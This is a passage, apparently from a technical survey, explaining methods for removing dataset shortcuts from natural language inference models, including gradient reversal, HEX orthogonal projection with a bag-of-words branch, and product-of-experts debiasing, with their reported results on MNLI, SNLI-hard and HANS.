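*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy dataset. Each premise and hypothesis is a single letter, *a* or *b*, and the premise entails the hypothesis only if the letters match. The hypotheses *a* and *b* are each entailed half the time, so an adversary that sees one letter can only guess, and gradient reversal has no label information to remove. A classifier that compares the two letters still gets every pair right. Zhou and Bansal's model makes such comparisons easy because its final classifier's input includes the difference between the two sentence vectors.

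This accounts for two of the three versions. In the "word and other sentence" version, the adversary could in principle learn to detect whether a word also occurs in the other sentence, but this version did worst on high-overlap non-entailments. The encoder may have been unable to remove evidence of such matches without also losing information it needs to compare the sentences, which NLI requires.

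Zhou and Bansal borrowed the idea of debiasing embeddings from research on gender bias, which tries, for example, to remove the male association from the word "doctor". They argue that the problems differ because a gender association belongs to the word itself, whereas a model learns to link "not" with contradiction from NLI data, and that link can change with the context. The tasks also differ in their outputs. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses gradient reversal in a model that scores job applicants, with an adversary that predicts gender. Gender and the hiring score are separate outputs, so hiding gender need not destroy the score.

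Attempts to remove gender bias from word embeddings may not have clearly succeeded either. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two methods and found that they mostly hid the bias. The distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and a classifier could recover it.

The problem seems to lie in how the classifier combines the vectors, so Zhou and Bansal turned to an alternative, orthogonal projection. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) had proposed it for images, alongside a gradient-reversal method, in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*.

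### Removing the cues in the hypothesis

Gradient reversal should suit cues that lie entirely in the hypothesis better, because an adversary can see them without the premise. Belinkov and colleagues derived such a method by reversing the usual question. A standard model learns the probability of the label given both sentences. They instead considered the probability of the *premise* given the hypothesis and the label, because a word like "nobody" may give away the label but doesn't reveal which premise it came with. By Bayes' rule,

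log p(premise | hypothesis, label) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) + log p(premise | hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis)

They treat the middle term as a constant. Training should then make the label easier to predict from both sentences and harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. They tried two ways of doing this:

- **Hypothesis-only adversary:** A second classifier predicts the label from the hypothesis vector, and gradient reversal trains the hypothesis encoder against it.
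- **Random premises:** For some training examples, they replace the premise with one from another example but keep the label. The reversed gradient then penalizes the hypothesis encoder when the model still predicts that label.

The first test of both methods used the letter dataset, with an extra letter *c* added to every entailed hypothesis in the training set. An ordinary model learned to rely only on *c* and scored 50% on test pairs without it. Both methods reached 100% with strong enough settings, though the random-premise method worked for fewer settings.

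They then trained Conneau and colleagues' sentence encoder on SNLI and tested it on twelve other test sets, five of which are shown in the table. SPR is the dataset with the "X was sentient" hypotheses, and SNLI-hard is the part of the SNLI test set that Gururangan and colleagues classed as hard.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Hypothesis-only adversary | Random premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 52.5% | +6.5 | +12.9 |
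| SICK | 25.6% | +1.8 | +31.1 |
| MNLI matched | 45.9% | +1.4 | −2.1 |
| SciTail | 58.1% | −0.5 | −7.1 |
| SNLI-hard | 68.0% | −1.8 | −12.4 |

The adversary raised accuracy on nine of the twelve test sets, but eight of those gains were below two points. Belinkov and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings and used each test set's development data to choose the best one for it. They did not tune the ordinary model this way, so some of the small gains may only reflect the tuning.

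Random premises produced larger gains on five test sets, but the models chosen for the twelve test sets lost an average of 11 points on SNLI itself, and one lost almost 50. The gain on SICK is also hard to interpret because the ordinary model scored below one third there, worse than random guessing among three labels. Changing how often the model predicts each label could alone have raised its score a great deal.

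SNLI-hard is the most direct test, since its sentences come from the same source as the training data but the cues in the hypothesis point to the wrong label. Both methods lowered accuracy on it. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that SNLI-hard may still contain useful biases, while one of their reviewers suggested that the encoder might have lost information in general. Stronger adversary settings increased both the gain on SICK, to 11 points, and the loss on SNLI-hard, to 4.2 points.

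### Hidden from the adversary, but still there

In a companion paper, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) tested whether the cues were gone from the vectors. They froze the trained hypothesis encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the label from the encoder's vectors. The new classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, even though the adversary had done badly during training.

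A classifier reached 63.3% accuracy even with an encoder whose weights were random, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The pretrained word vectors, which the adversarial training had left unchanged, probably contain much of the label information. With random premises and strong settings, the new classifier scored below the random encoder's level, but NLI accuracy also fell.

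*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) had already reported the same problem in another task. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets and used gradient reversal to hide each writer's race, which they inferred from dialect. The tweets were split evenly between two racial groups, so random guessing would identify the group correctly 50% of the time.

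| Classifier predicting race | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| new classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | 64.5% |
| the adversary itself, after 50 passes over the data | 49.0% |
| new classifier, encoder trained with the adversary | 56.0% |
| the same, on tweets not used in the adversarial training | 59.7% |

The new classifier had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, but it had the advantage of training after the encoder had stopped changing. During adversarial training, the encoder only has to defeat the adversary as it is at that moment. If the adversary has learned that a high value means one group, the encoder can reverse the code so that a high value means the other. The adversary's predictions are then wrong, although the vector contains as much information as before. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that researchers cannot trust the adversary's score and should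 always check with a separately trained classifier.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, qualified the result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the experiments on gender and age and found that the new classifier's accuracy mostly fell to about 50% on text from other collections. It had apparently learned patterns peculiar to the original sample. This is less of an objection in NLI, where a shortcut is by definition a pattern that may hold only for data like the training set. Finding out whether a model still uses the information a new classifier can recover requires other tests of debiased models.

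### More adversaries

One response is to train against several adversaries at once, so that the encoder can't retain the information by defeating only one. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model couldn't learn its main task. *BLIND* (2022) also reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical. It cites later methods that remove such information more effectively, including some that compute the erasure directly instead of training an adversary.

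Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had more success on SNLI. They trained the encoder against up to 20 adversaries. They then froze it, trained 20 new linear classifiers on the hypothesis vectors and reported the highest accuracy among them.

| Entries in the vector | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
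|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65% | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| 512 | 65% | 52% | 45% | 44% |
| 1,024 | 66% | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| 2,048 | 66% | 62% | 58% | 53% |

Label information is harder to remove from larger vectors, which helps explain why training against a single adversary had failed on the standard encoder's 2,048-entry vectors. But these figures only measure the label information that a linear classifier can detect. After 512-entry vectors were trained against five linear adversaries, a new linear classifier scored 44%, while a small non-linear network still scored 66%. Training against non-linear adversaries instead lowered the non-linear network's score only to 60%.

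With 20 adversaries, accuracy on SNLI-hard was 1.6 points higher than with ordinary training, a statistically significant gain. The average gain across 13 test sets, including SNLI itself, was 2.5 points. Most of that came from two test sets on which the ordinary model scored below 40%, and the average gain on the other eleven was 0.6 points. Accuracy on the standard SNLI test set also rose, by 0.8 points. The hypothesis cues are useful there, so a model that stopped using them would normally lose accuracy. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a general effect of adversarial training rather than from removing the cues.

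### How much should a model forget?

Removing a cue completely would be a mistake if the cue is genuinely related to the label. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, make this argument about medical and demographic data. Suppose that a share π₁ of one group and π₀ of another has a certain label. If a model's vectors reveal nothing about the group, it must predict that label equally often for both, and its error rates e₁ and e₀ then satisfy

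e₁ + e₀ ≥ |π₁ − π₀|

The same formula applies to word overlap. By McCoy and colleagues' count, 89% of the MNLI pairs with full overlap are entailments, compared with about 33% of the rest. If a model's vectors contained no information about full overlap, its error rates on the two groups would add up to at least 56%. Such a model could get every other pair right only by getting more than half of the full-overlap pairs wrong.

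Parikh and colleagues prefer a weaker requirement, that the vectors reveal nothing about the group among examples *with the same label*. On their five tabular datasets, meeting this requirement lowered a ranking score (where guessing gets 0.5) by at most 0.03, while removing all group information lowered it by 0.07 to 0.19. For NLI, the weaker requirement would let a model predict entailment more often when overlap is high, as long as it recognized non-entailments equally well at every level of overlap.

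## How does a bag-of-words sub-model with orthogonal projection work, and how well?

This method trains the main model alongside a bag-of-words model. During training, it removes from their joint output the part that the bag-of-words model's output can explain. It worked much better than gradient reversal in Zhou and Bansal's experiments, where accuracy on the hard examples rose by 9 to 11 points on four tests and accuracy on MNLI fell by 1.4 points. But the projection removes only linear dependence and isn't used in the final predictions. Zhou and Bansal also tried the method only on sentence encoders.

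### Why train against a model that ignores word order?

A bag-of-words model ignores word order, so it can't learn patterns that depend on it, but it can learn to predict the label from word overlap or from words like "not". Zhou and Bansal therefore treat any pattern such a model can learn as suspect. If training doesn't reward the main model for using those patterns, it should have to learn others, including ones that depend on sentence structure.

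Unlike adding training examples, this method doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance, because a bag-of-words model can pick up any shortcut that depends only on which words occur. The projection changes how the classifier uses the word vectors but, unlike gradient reversal, doesn't change the vectors themselves.

Ordinary training seems to do little to make models use word order. Williams and colleagues' bag-of-words baseline scored 64.8% on matched MNLI, compared with 66.9% for a BiLSTM, though ESIM scored 72.3%. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (Nie, Wang and Bansal, 2018) found that removing the recurrent layers from existing models, or shuffling the words during training, lowered accuracy only slightly.

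One difficulty is that a bag-of-words model scoring nearly twice as well as chance is probably using a good deal of real evidence as well as shortcuts. Even without word order, a model can learn that dogs sitting on a couch aren't running through a field.

### The two branches

The main branch is a three-layer BiLSTM sentence encoder. It starts from pretrained word vectors and produces one vector for the premise, h₁, and one for the hypothesis, h₂. The model then forms the pair vector

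[h₁ ; h₂ ; h₁ − h₂ ; h₁ ⊙ h₂]

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. This is Conneau and colleagues' arrangement, except that the difference keeps its sign. A small network turns the pair vector into the main branch's representation, u_main.

The bag-of-words branch works as follows:

1. It looks up the vector of each word in a sentence.
2. A self-attention layer replaces each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words in that sentence.
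3. The branch averages the results to get one vector for the sentence.
4. It combines the vectors of the two sentences into a pair vector in the same way as the main branch, and its own small network turns this into u_bow.

Self-attention does not depend on word order, so BERT and similar models add information about each word's position before they apply it. Zhou and Bansal leave that information out, so shuffling a sentence only reorders the attention layer's output vectors and does not change their average. They included the layer because it improved performance, probably by letting the sub-model capture which words occur together.

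This branch can use both kinds of shortcut. A word such as "never" shifts the average for the hypothesis, and heavy overlap makes the two averages similar, so h₁ − h₂ is small. For "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor", the difference is zero.

### The projection

A final classifier, f, takes the two representations side by side and returns three scores for each sentence pair, one per label. Replacing one of the representations with zeros gives two further outputs:

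| Output | Calculation | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| F_A | f([u_bow ; u_main]) | both branches |
| F_P | f([0 ; u_main]) | the main branch only |
| F_G | f([u_bow ; 0]) | the bag-of-words branch only |

Each output is a matrix with one row for every example in the batch (the group of examples the model processes in one training step) and one column for every label. The projection then computes

F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ) F_A

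where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ turns rows into columns.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced this step under the name HEX, derive it from ordinary linear regression. Take column k of F_A, which contains the scores for one label across the batch. Regression finds the weights β that come closest to reproducing this column from the columns of F_G:

minimize ‖F_A⁽ᵏ⁾ − F_G β‖², which gives β = (F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_GᵀF_A⁽ᵏ⁾

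Subtracting the best reproduction, F_G β, from the column leaves the residuals, the part that the bag-of-words scores cannot reproduce. Doing this for every column gives the formula for F_L. Each column of F_L is then orthogonal to each column of F_G, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero.

The calculation works across the examples of a batch, so the F_L scores of a sentence pair depend on which other pairs are in the batch. The batch must contain more examples than there are labels. With only three examples, a combination of the three columns of F_G could normally reproduce any column exactly, and nothing would remain. With fewer than three, the inverse in the formula doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues worked out an alternative for small batches based on heteroscedastic regression, from which HEX gets its name. It was slow and sensitive to noise, so they recommend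 larger batches instead.

### A worked example

Suppose a batch has four examples, and consider only the scores for contradiction. The first two hypotheses contain "not", and the bag-of-words branch scores the examples by this word alone, so F_G = (2, 2, −2, −2). The two branches together give F_A = (3, 1, −1, −3). Then:

- F_GᵀF_G = 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16
- F_GᵀF_A = 6 + 2 + 2 + 6 = 16
- β = 16/16 = 1
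- F_L = (3, 1, −1, −3) − 1 × (2, 2, −2, −2) = (1, −1, 1, −1)

| Example | Hypothesis contains "not" | F_G | F_A | F_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | no | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | no | −2 | −3 | −1 |

Before the projection, both examples with "not" have higher contradiction scores than the two without it. Afterwards, one example in each pair has a high score and the other has a low score. The projection leaves only the difference between examples that the bag-of-words branch scored equally.

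Subtracting F_G from F_A gives the same result here only because β is 1. If F_G were (1, 1, −1, −1), subtraction would leave (2, 0, 0, −2), which is still higher on average for the examples with "not". Regression would set β to 2 and again leave (1, −1, 1, −1).

The projection also limits which labels the model can fit during training. Suppose the two examples with "not" are contradictions and the other two aren't. The ideal scores would be positive for the first two and negative for the last two, but orthogonality requires both pairs of scores to have the same sum. The projected scores therefore can't fit these labels, however well the main branch represents the sentences.

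A batch with exceptions to the rule is easier to fit, provided the exceptions get large scores. Suppose that three of six hypotheses contain "not", and that two of those three are contradictions, compared with one of the other three. Four examples then follow the rule and two break it. Scores of (1, 1, −2, −1, −1, 2) classify all six correctly and are orthogonal to (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), where 1 marks a hypothesis with "not". The exceptions need scores twice as large because they are half as common as the regular cases. This pressure to score exceptions strongly may be much of the reason the method helps on hard examples.

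### Training and prediction

Zhou and Bansal train the whole model to minimize

L = 1.0 · L(F_L) + 0.3 · L(F_G)

where each term is the usual classification loss for that output. The second term trains the bag-of-words branch to predict the label. Wang and colleagues, who treated this term as optional, warn that the weaker branch may otherwise learn something irrelevant. The projection would then remove nothing of importance, and the result would be an ordinary model.

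Two steps borrowed from Wang and colleagues make training more stable: starting from a model that has already learned the task, with its bottom layer kept fixed, and normalizing each column of the two representations within every batch to put them on the same scale. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy still sometimes fluctuated dramatically during training, and they chose the version with the best validation score.

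The finished model predicts from F_P, the unprojected output of the main branch, so it can label a single sentence pair and doesn't need the bag-of-words branch. But the training loss is never computed on F_P itself.

If the final classifier is a single linear layer, F_A is the sum of F_P and F_G, apart from a constant. The projection removes F_G completely, so F_L is what remains of F_P after the same regression. The loss on F_L therefore doesn't reward the main branch for scores that the bag-of-words branch can reproduce, but it doesn't directly penalize them either. The main branch starts from a model that already relies on shortcuts, so F_P could keep some of that reliance.

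### Where the method comes from

Wang and colleagues designed HEX for image classifiers that rely on texture or background rather than the object. They used a small network based on the gray-level co-occurrence matrix in place of a bag-of-words model. The matrix records how often each pair of brightness levels occurs in neighboring pixels, and it captures texture but very little about shape.

One test used a mixture of four collections of digit images. A classifier that used only the texture features identified which collection an image came from 69% to 74% of the time (chance is 25%), but identified the digit only 14% to 16% of the time (chance is 10%). The texture features were thus almost useless for identifying digits, whereas a bag-of-words model is of some use for NLI.

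Another of their experiments shows why this matters. They trained networks to recognize facial expressions in pictures whose backgrounds were correlated with the expression. When they replaced the texture branch with an ordinary one-layer network, accuracy fell faster than with other methods as the correlation grew stronger. They think the ordinary network also learned real features of the expressions, which the projection then removed.

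HEX had mixed results on the Office dataset, which has pictures of 31 kinds of object from Amazon, a webcam and a DSLR camera. Wang and colleagues trained on two sources and tested on the third, and averaged the accuracy over five runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Without HEX | HEX, predicting with F_P | HEX, predicting with F_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, webcam | DSLR | 40.5% | 34.3% | 21.6% |
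| DSLR, webcam | Amazon | 11.2% | 14.7% | 5.5% |
| Amazon, DSLR | webcam | 40.0% | 37.8% | 15.1% |

HEX improved accuracy only on the Amazon pictures. Wang and colleagues consider this encouraging because the webcam and DSLR pictures have similar backgrounds, which helps a model trained on one and tested on the other. A model that ignored the background would lose this advantage and do better only on Amazon. The results fit this explanation but would also fit others, and the difference on the webcam pictures is no larger than the variation between runs.

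Predicting with F_L was much worse in all three cases, although Wang and colleagues found no significant difference on their synthetic datasets. The projection seems to remove information that the classifier needs, so using F_P may be necessary as well as convenient.

On another collection, with photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, HEX raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 70.2%, slightly more than gradient reversal (69.5%). Later tests in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) were less favorable. On small photos with altered colors and textures, HEX averaged 63.6% and ordinary training 63.9%. On black-and-white sketches of a thousand kinds of object, HEX scored 12.9% and ordinary training 12.0%.

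HEX did worst in a test by Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*. They trained networks on handwritten digits with colored backgrounds, where the color indicated the digit in 99% to 99.9% of the images. On test images with randomly assigned colors, an ordinary network averaged 51.2% accuracy and HEX 18.0%. HEX also lowered accuracy on images colored like the training set from 100% to 74.1%. Its texture branch wasn't designed to detect color, so the projection removed other information and left the color information in place. The method therefore depends on a weak model that captures the shortcut and little else.

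### Results on NLI

Zhou and Bansal ran the BiLSTM five times with ordinary training and five times with the bag-of-words branch. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation across runs. "Hard" again means the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Test | Examples | Ordinary training | With the bag-of-words branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | all | 69.8% ± 0.3 | 68.4% ± 0.3 |
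| Contradiction words, balanced | all | 70.5% ± 0.8 | 72.6% ± 0.8 |
| | hard | 45.7% ± 2.3 | 56.3% ± 1.7 |
| Contradiction words, extended stress set | all | 50.9% ± 1.5 | 54.9% ± 0.7 |
| | hard | 38.7% ± 3.9 | 48.0% ± 1.4 |
| Word overlap, balanced | all | 76.3% ± 0.6 | 75.1% ± 0.9 |
| | hard | 59.4% ± 0.8 | 69.3% ± 1.5 |
| Word overlap, stress test | all | 58.2% ± 3.0 | 60.8% ± 1.1 |
| | hard | 37.6% ± 9.6 | 46.6% ± 4.6 |

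Three of the four gains on hard examples are far larger than chance variation would explain. The fourth, a 9-point gain on the overlap stress test, is less certain. It is slightly less than two standard errors because the results of ordinary training vary so much from run to run. However, the gain was almost the same with a two-layer encoder, where accuracy on these examples rose from 40.5% to 49.6%. The other three gains with that encoder were between 9 and 10 points, so the result doesn't depend on the exact depth of the network.

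Part of each gain on the balanced sets comes from a change in how often the model gives each answer. For contradiction words, accuracy on the contradictions, which are the easy half, fell from about 95% to 89%. Overall accuracy still rose by two points because accuracy on the other half rose by more.

On the balanced overlap set, accuracy on the non-entailments rose by about 10 points, but accuracy on the entailments fell by about 12, from 93% to 81%. By itself, this would suggest that the model had only become more reluctant to answer "entailment".

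The stress test is evidence against that explanation. Its hard examples are entailments with reduced overlap, so a model that had only become more reluctant to predict entailment would have done worse on them. Instead, accuracy on these examples rose from 37.6% to 46.6%. If entailments make up about a third of the set, accuracy on the other pairs hardly changed. The model accepted fewer hypotheses when overlap was high and more when it was low, as one would expect if it relied less on overlap in general. This pattern is the best evidence for the method, though it includes the noisiest of the four results.

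Variations on the method brought little further improvement. Combining it with changes to the training data didn't help. Zhou and Bansal also tried two bag-of-words branches with different starting weights, hoping to capture a wider range of shortcuts. This version did better than a single branch on the overlap stress test but the same or worse on the other tests. In their preliminary experiments, gradient reversal against the bag-of-words branch was less effective than the projection.

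### A word-importance example

Zhou and Bansal used LIME, a method that randomly deletes words from the input to estimate how much each one contributes to a prediction. They applied it to an example that the ordinary model wrongly labeled a contradiction and found that the prediction depended almost entirely on the word "no" in the hypothesis.

After training with the bag-of-words branch, the model labeled the example correctly. It gave more weight to other words, including "bad", which occurs in both sentences, and the time-related words "passed" in the premise and "longer" in the hypothesis. But "no" still pushed the prediction strongly toward contradiction.

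The example is consistent with a weaker contradiction-word bias, but it doesn't show that the model had begun to use sentence structure. Matching "bad" with "bad" is a form of word overlap, which a bag-of-words model could do. LIME can't show this either, because it measures the effect of deleting words, not reordering them. Zhou and Bansal give a second example, from the stress set, in which weight moved from the added words "and" and "not" to words such as "have" and "before". They chose it as a borderline case, where the prediction changed only moderately.

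### Does the projection remove the shortcuts?

One reason it may not is that orthogonal outputs can still depend on each other. Suppose the bag-of-words scores for four examples are (−2, −1, 1, 2) and the projected scores are (1.5, −1.5, −1.5, 1.5). The two sets of scores are orthogonal, but each projected score equals the squared bag-of-words score minus 2.5. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that removing the correlation between two variables leaves any non-linear dependence in place.

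Bahng and colleagues therefore replaced the projection with a penalty based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure that is zero only if two outputs are independent. On the colored digits with random test colors, their method averaged 62.7% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for HEX. However, their weak model could detect color and the one in HEX could not, so these results don't fairly compare the penalty with the projection.

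The projection can also miss shortcuts because the bag-of-words branch produces only three scores per example. These scores form three columns across a batch, so the projection can remove up to three combinations of shortcuts from each batch, but a dataset may contain far more than three shortcuts. Suppose that in a batch of four, the effect of "not" on the contradiction score is (1, 1, −1, −1) and the effect of low overlap is (1, −1, 1, −1). If the bag-of-words branch adds the two, its contradiction scores are (2, 0, 0, −2). The main branch could then subtract the second effect from the first and get (0, 2, −2, 0), which is orthogonal to those scores but still consists entirely of shortcuts.

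The bag-of-words branch also can't learn everything that is possible without word order, because it summarizes each sentence separately. The decomposable attention model ignores word order too, but it compares the two sentences word by word and scores 72% on MNLI, higher than Zhou and Bansal's BiLSTM. The main branch could therefore learn many patterns that don't depend on word order but that the bag-of-words branch misses, and the projection would not remove them.

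The main model's accuracy on MNLI fell by only 1.4 points, which also suggests that it still uses much of what a bag-of-words model can learn. A bag-of-words model alone gets about 65% of MNLI right, so the main model's accuracy would probably have fallen much further if it used none of that information.

### Is this the right thing to remove?

A more complete projection could do more harm than good. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) argue that in text, the features behind a shortcut often carry useful meaning too, so removing them entirely could make predictions much worse. Haohan Wang, the third author, is also the first author of the HEX paper. He, Zha and Wang's bag-of-words classifier scored 66.1% on MNLI and 81.2% on SNLI, but they note that not all of such a model's accuracy is due to bias, because it represents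 a range of possible meanings of a sentence.

The loss in accuracy seems to depend on what else the main model can learn. When He and colleagues used a different method to debias models against their bag-of-words classifier, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell only from 84.5% to 82.1%, but decomposable attention's fell from 72.2% to 56.3%. Decomposable attention also ignores word order, so it has little else to use.

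Orthogonality may also be the wrong condition. A good NLI model and a bag-of-words model will have correlated outputs even if they use completely different methods, because both tend to predict the correct label. HEX removes this correlation along with any other, as in the batch where "not" gave the right answer for all four examples.

In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) require the two models to be independent only among examples with the same label, as in Parikh, Petersen and colleagues' work on fairness. This weaker condition lets both models predict that an example is a contradiction, as long as they use different evidence.

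### How far do the results carry over?

Zhou and Bansal tuned the method's settings on the mismatched versions of the stress tests and reported results on the matched versions. The two versions contain different sentences but the same edits, so the settings may suit the particular phrases used in those edits. The gains on the balanced sets are more trustworthy because those sets were not used for tuning. However, entailments and non-entailments in the balanced sets may differ in how much the premise and hypothesis overlap.

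The method was not tested on HANS, whose non-entailments include sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. The bag-of-words branch cannot distinguish the two sentences in such a pair, so only the main branch could get these pairs right. Better accuracy on them, without a similar loss on the entailments, would be direct evidence that the method makes a model use word order.

The results also cover only sentence encoders. Zhou and Bansal left cross-attention models such as ESIM and BERT for future work, because these lack the single sentence-pair vector the method uses. The formula could in principle apply to them, since the projection needs only the scores of the two branches. But no one seems to have published a version for BERT or independently replicated the original result.

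Other researchers have used bag-of-words models to debias BERT without a projection. Clark and colleagues trained one together with BERT as an ensemble, which raised accuracy on HANS from 61.0% to 64.4% and lowered it on mismatched MNLI from 84.3% to 83.3%. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) uses a bag-of-words model only to select training data. After its usual training, BERT trains further on the examples that the bag-of-words model never learned, or learned and then forgot. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 8.4 points, to 70.5%.

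## How does training alongside a deliberately biased model work?

Researchers train a weak model that relies on shortcuts, then train the main model in combination with it, so the main model learns mostly from the examples the weak model gets wrong. They then discard the weak model. With BERT, this usually raises accuracy on HANS from about 62% to between 64% and 70%, but it can lower accuracy on MNLI by up to four points.

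These methods change how much the model learns from each example. Most of them need only the two models' predicted probabilities, so they work with BERT as well as with sentence encoders. Gradient reversal and the HEX projection are instead meant to remove information from a model's vectors or scores.

### The product of experts

The basic version multiplies the two models' predictions. If the biased model gives the three labels the probabilities p_b and the main model gives them p_m, the combined prediction is

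p̂ = softmax(log p_b + log p_m)

Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and the softmax rescales the products so they sum to one. Training minimizes the usual loss, −log p̂(correct label), but adjusts only the main model's weights. At test time, the main model makes predictions alone.

The effect on learning depends on the gradient of this loss with respect to the main model's score for the correct label, which is p̂(correct label) − 1. The more negative the gradient, the more a training step raises that score. Suppose the main model is undecided and gives each label 1/3. In ordinary training, the gradient is 1/3 − 1 = −0.67. In the product, an undecided main model changes nothing, so p̂ is the biased model's prediction. Suppose also that the hypothesis contains "not". If the pair is a contradiction, the biased model might give the correct label 0.9, and the gradient shrinks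 in magnitude to −0.10. If the pair is an entailment, the biased model might give the correct label only 0.05, and the gradient grows in magnitude to −0.95.

The last column of the table shows what happens once the main model gives the correct label 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each.

| Biased model | Gradient, main model undecided | Gradient, main model at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| none, or equally unsure of all labels | −0.67 | −0.10 |
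| gives the correct label 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| gives the correct label 0.05 and a wrong one 0.9 | −0.95 | −0.51 |

In the bottom row, the main model is already right, but the gradient is still large because the biased model's confident error pulls the product toward the wrong label. The main model has to compensate for that error, as Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from others' mistakes*, so training keeps raising its score for the correct label.

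Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, give a probabilistic reason for multiplying. Divide the information in an example into the biased features, x_b, and everything else, x_r. If the two are independent among examples with the same label, then

p(label | x) ∝ p(label | x_r) · p(label | x_b) / p(label)

The last factor, p(label), is the same for every label in MNLI, so it can be ignored. If the biased model supplies p(label | x_b), the main model has to supply p(label | x_r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut. No one could train a model on x_r directly, because removing the overlapping words from a pair of sentences would leave little text.

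### Fitting what the biased model leaves over

He et al. independently arrived at the same formula from the idea of fitting residuals. They train a biased classifier, freeze it, and add its scores to the main model's, so the main model must fit what the biased classifier doesn't explain. They tried three biased classifiers on MNLI: BERT given only the hypothesis (52.5% accurate), the bag-of-words classifier (66.1%), and a small network using hand-chosen features such as shared words, Jaccard similarity and the presence of "not" (65.4%).

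A simpler approach is to delete every training example that the biased classifier gets right. He et al. tried this too, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to between 51.7% and 65.5%. With residual fitting, it stayed above 81%. Deletion discards even examples where the biased classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 0.6, while residual fitting still learns something from them.

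Their HANS scores are F1 scores, not accuracies. A model that always answers "entailment" gets an F1 of 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment. The biased classifier got exactly these two scores because its hand-chosen features captured the shortcut so well. The table gives the main model's results.

| Biased classifier | BERT on MNLI | Non-entailment F1: lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
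|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| hypothesis only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| bag of words | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| hand-chosen features | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

As expected, the hand-chosen features worked best on two of the three groups. The 79.8 in the second row is surprising because a classifier that never sees the premise can't detect overlap. But Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, found that using a hypothesis-only model lowered BERT's HANS accuracy from 61.9% to 60.4%. The debiased BERT in He and colleagues' experiment also trained for eight passes over the data, compared with four for the ordinary one, and HANS scores vary a great deal between runs. The 79.8 is therefore weak evidence that removing one shortcut removes another.

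The method needs some training examples that contradict the shortcut, because a biased classifier that is always right leaves the main model with no gradient. He et al. added a word to SNLI hypotheses that named a label. The label was correct in a chosen share of the training examples and random in the test set. When the word was right in 90% of training examples, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy and debiased ones lost at most about 5. When it was right in all of them, every model fell to chance accuracy.

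### A mixing weight that depends on the example

The product of experts can go wrong if the main model can predict the biased model's errors. Clark and colleagues showed this with an artificial version of MNLI. They added a first token to each hypothesis, which usually revealed the label, and a last token, which indicated whether the first was informative or random. Their biased model received only the first token.

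When the last token signaled that the first token was random, the main model learned to cancel the biased model's prediction by using the shortcut in reverse. It gave the label named by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

Their remedy, learned mixing, multiplies the biased model's contribution by a weight that the main model computes for each example:

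p̂ = softmax(log p_m + g(x) · log p_b), with g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h))

Here h is the main model's last hidden vector and w is a learned vector. The logarithm keeps g(x) from becoming negative. On the artificial data, g(x) was almost exactly 0 where the first token was random and averaged 1.91 elsewhere. The model trained with g(x) reached 75.8% accuracy on test data with random first tokens, compared with 71.9% for the plain product, 63.2% for ordinary training and 78.9% for a model trained without the artificial bias.

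Learned mixing has its own weakness. Training can set g(x) near zero for every example, which turns the method back into ordinary training. Clark and colleagues therefore add an entropy term to the loss:

R = λ · H( softmax( g(x) · log p_b ) )

The entropy H is highest when the three probabilities are equal, as they are when g(x) is zero. Penalizing H forces the biased model to have some influence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

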